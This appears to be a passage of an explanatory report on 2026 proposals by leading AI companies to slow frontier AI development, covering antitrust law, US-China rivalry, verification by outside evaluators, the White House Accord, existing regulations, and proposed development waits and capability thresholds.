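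I think calling for a slowdown cost these companies little and may have helped Anthropic sell its shares, but this doesn't show that the calls were insincere. A limit that keeps companies in their current order benefits the leader most. OpenAI supported one while it was behind on revenue and test scores, and its pause and the shelved model appear to have been expensive. Musk's support is weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company further behind gains if the leaders slow down and it doesn't.

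### Agreements between rivals

American competition law makes a joint slowdown risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as those to fix prices or cut output, as illegal whatever the justification. Companies that break the law can owe three times the damage they caused, and executives can go to prison. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact to slow the development of AI could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. A federal law on joint research offers only partial protection.

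Concern for public safety is a weak defence in antitrust law. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society defended its ban on engineers bidding against each other on price by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that competitors could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

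How an agreement is written may still matter. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the laboratories had limited their options by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety protocols and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law already protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe, because a restraint on competition can be legal if it is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project.

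Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under the protection of a waiver. The government does not appear to have granted any exemption by early December.

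Several current and former officials think no antitrust waiver is necessary. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the antitrust division, invited any frontier laboratory with a concern to come and discuss it, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks without a waiver. But such talks are easier to justify legally than agreements between rivals on their pace of development or release dates. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the closest official guidance, from 2014, covers the exchange of technical information about cyberattacks. That guidance doesn't settle whether such agreements are allowed. The government withdrew its broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had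 not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

The companies don't need permission to slow down individually and announce it, or to lobby together for a law that binds all of them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can pace each other without a contract, because each watches the other and speeds up if the other does. American law generally allows companies to respond to what they see rivals doing, as long as they don't agree on the response. Public reports from evaluators could therefore partly substitute for an agreement by showing companies what their rivals are doing.

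Exempting AI companies from competition law would also be risky, because developers could use a broad exemption to agree on weaker safeguards as easily as on slower progress. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for a similar agreement not to clean their exhaust any better than the rules required.

### Washington, Beijing and free models

Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Romero. When he met the companies' leaders at the White House on 29 September, the message was to press ahead and police themselves, as summarised in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to keep China down and preserve an American monopoly. The US and Chinese governments did agree that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could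 be useful after an accident but does not limit the pace of AI development.

Amodei wants to slow AI development in the United States while tightening controls on the export of advanced chips to China, to preserve the American lead. The Chinese government has reason to distrust a plan that combines a request for cooperation with a chip embargo. But the American companies could slow down somewhat even without Beijing's cooperation. If they are six to twelve months ahead, a joint delay of three months would use up a quarter to a half of their lead. The lead may shrink by less than that, because Chinese developers learn partly from the outputs of American models and would have less to copy.

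Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are harder to include in any agreement, and a developer can't recall one after publishing it. In September the best of them scored about 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, 12 points behind the leader. A long pause, whether joint or by Anthropic alone, would give these cheaper competitors time to catch up.

### Checking a slowdown

The nuclear treaty that Anthropic cited in June worked partly because inspectors could visit bases and count missiles. A large data centre is easy to see, but nobody can tell from outside whether its computers are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Altman said on 18 November that he did not know whether Anthropic's development was safe, that Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing, and that a race "in the fog of war" was bad.

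Embedded evaluators are meant to reduce that uncertainty. Anthropic has begun working with some, and OpenAI announced in November that it was bringing in the research groups METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given its evaluators the full access it promised, mainly because both have trade secrets to protect. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. This raises the same problem as New York's garages, which relied on business from the motorists whose cars they tested. An evaluator chosen by a government or paid from a common fund would have less reason to be lenient.

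### The Accord and the existing rules

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms:

- Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't break into other systems.
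- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards, and the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. The Accord has no legal force, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *US AI accord* (Kumari) points out that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a standard test. It also doesn't limit when a company may train or release a model, or specify what happens if an auditor objects. Its main value for pacing may be that Meta, which had not supported a slowdown, has now promised to let outsiders check its controls.

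Hardly any binding rules control when developers can release a model. California has required frontier developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict a model or order its withdrawal. None of these laws makes a developer wait for approval or test for a minimum period.

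China comes closer, because companies there must pass a security assessment and register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public. In 2023, Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone only after it had official approval. But the assessment is largely about political content, and it doesn't limit what a company trains or uses internally.

### Two proposed limits

In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to regulate companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally, and before releasing it. They would also have to submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. The authorities could block a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter rules, and companies that follow the federal rules to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness.

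His most novel proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, with an exemption for safety and security work.

If a developer needs 120 days to turn one model into the next and can't start until the wait is over, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 12% longer and a 90-day wait makes it 75% longer. If AI later cuts the work to ten days, the developer could produce 36 generations a year without a wait but fewer than four with a 90-day one. The rule would therefore do little while people and older models still do much of the research, and would matter most if AI began improving itself rapidly. It would also be difficult to enforce, because someone would have to decide which experiments count as safety work. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objected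 that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it.

OpenAI proposed to limit how capable models become, rather than how quickly they improve each other. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI has decided to publish its own progress on this measure, although the information is commercially sensitive.

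Perplexity is easy to measure, and an auditor could check it, but scores are comparable only if developers use the same text and adjust for how each model divides it into tokens. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a model could become more dangerous without reaching the next threshold. OpenAI says it would use perplexity alongside other tests.

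Amodei published his proposals while Anthropic was preparing for the Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Any bill the Democrats pass would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
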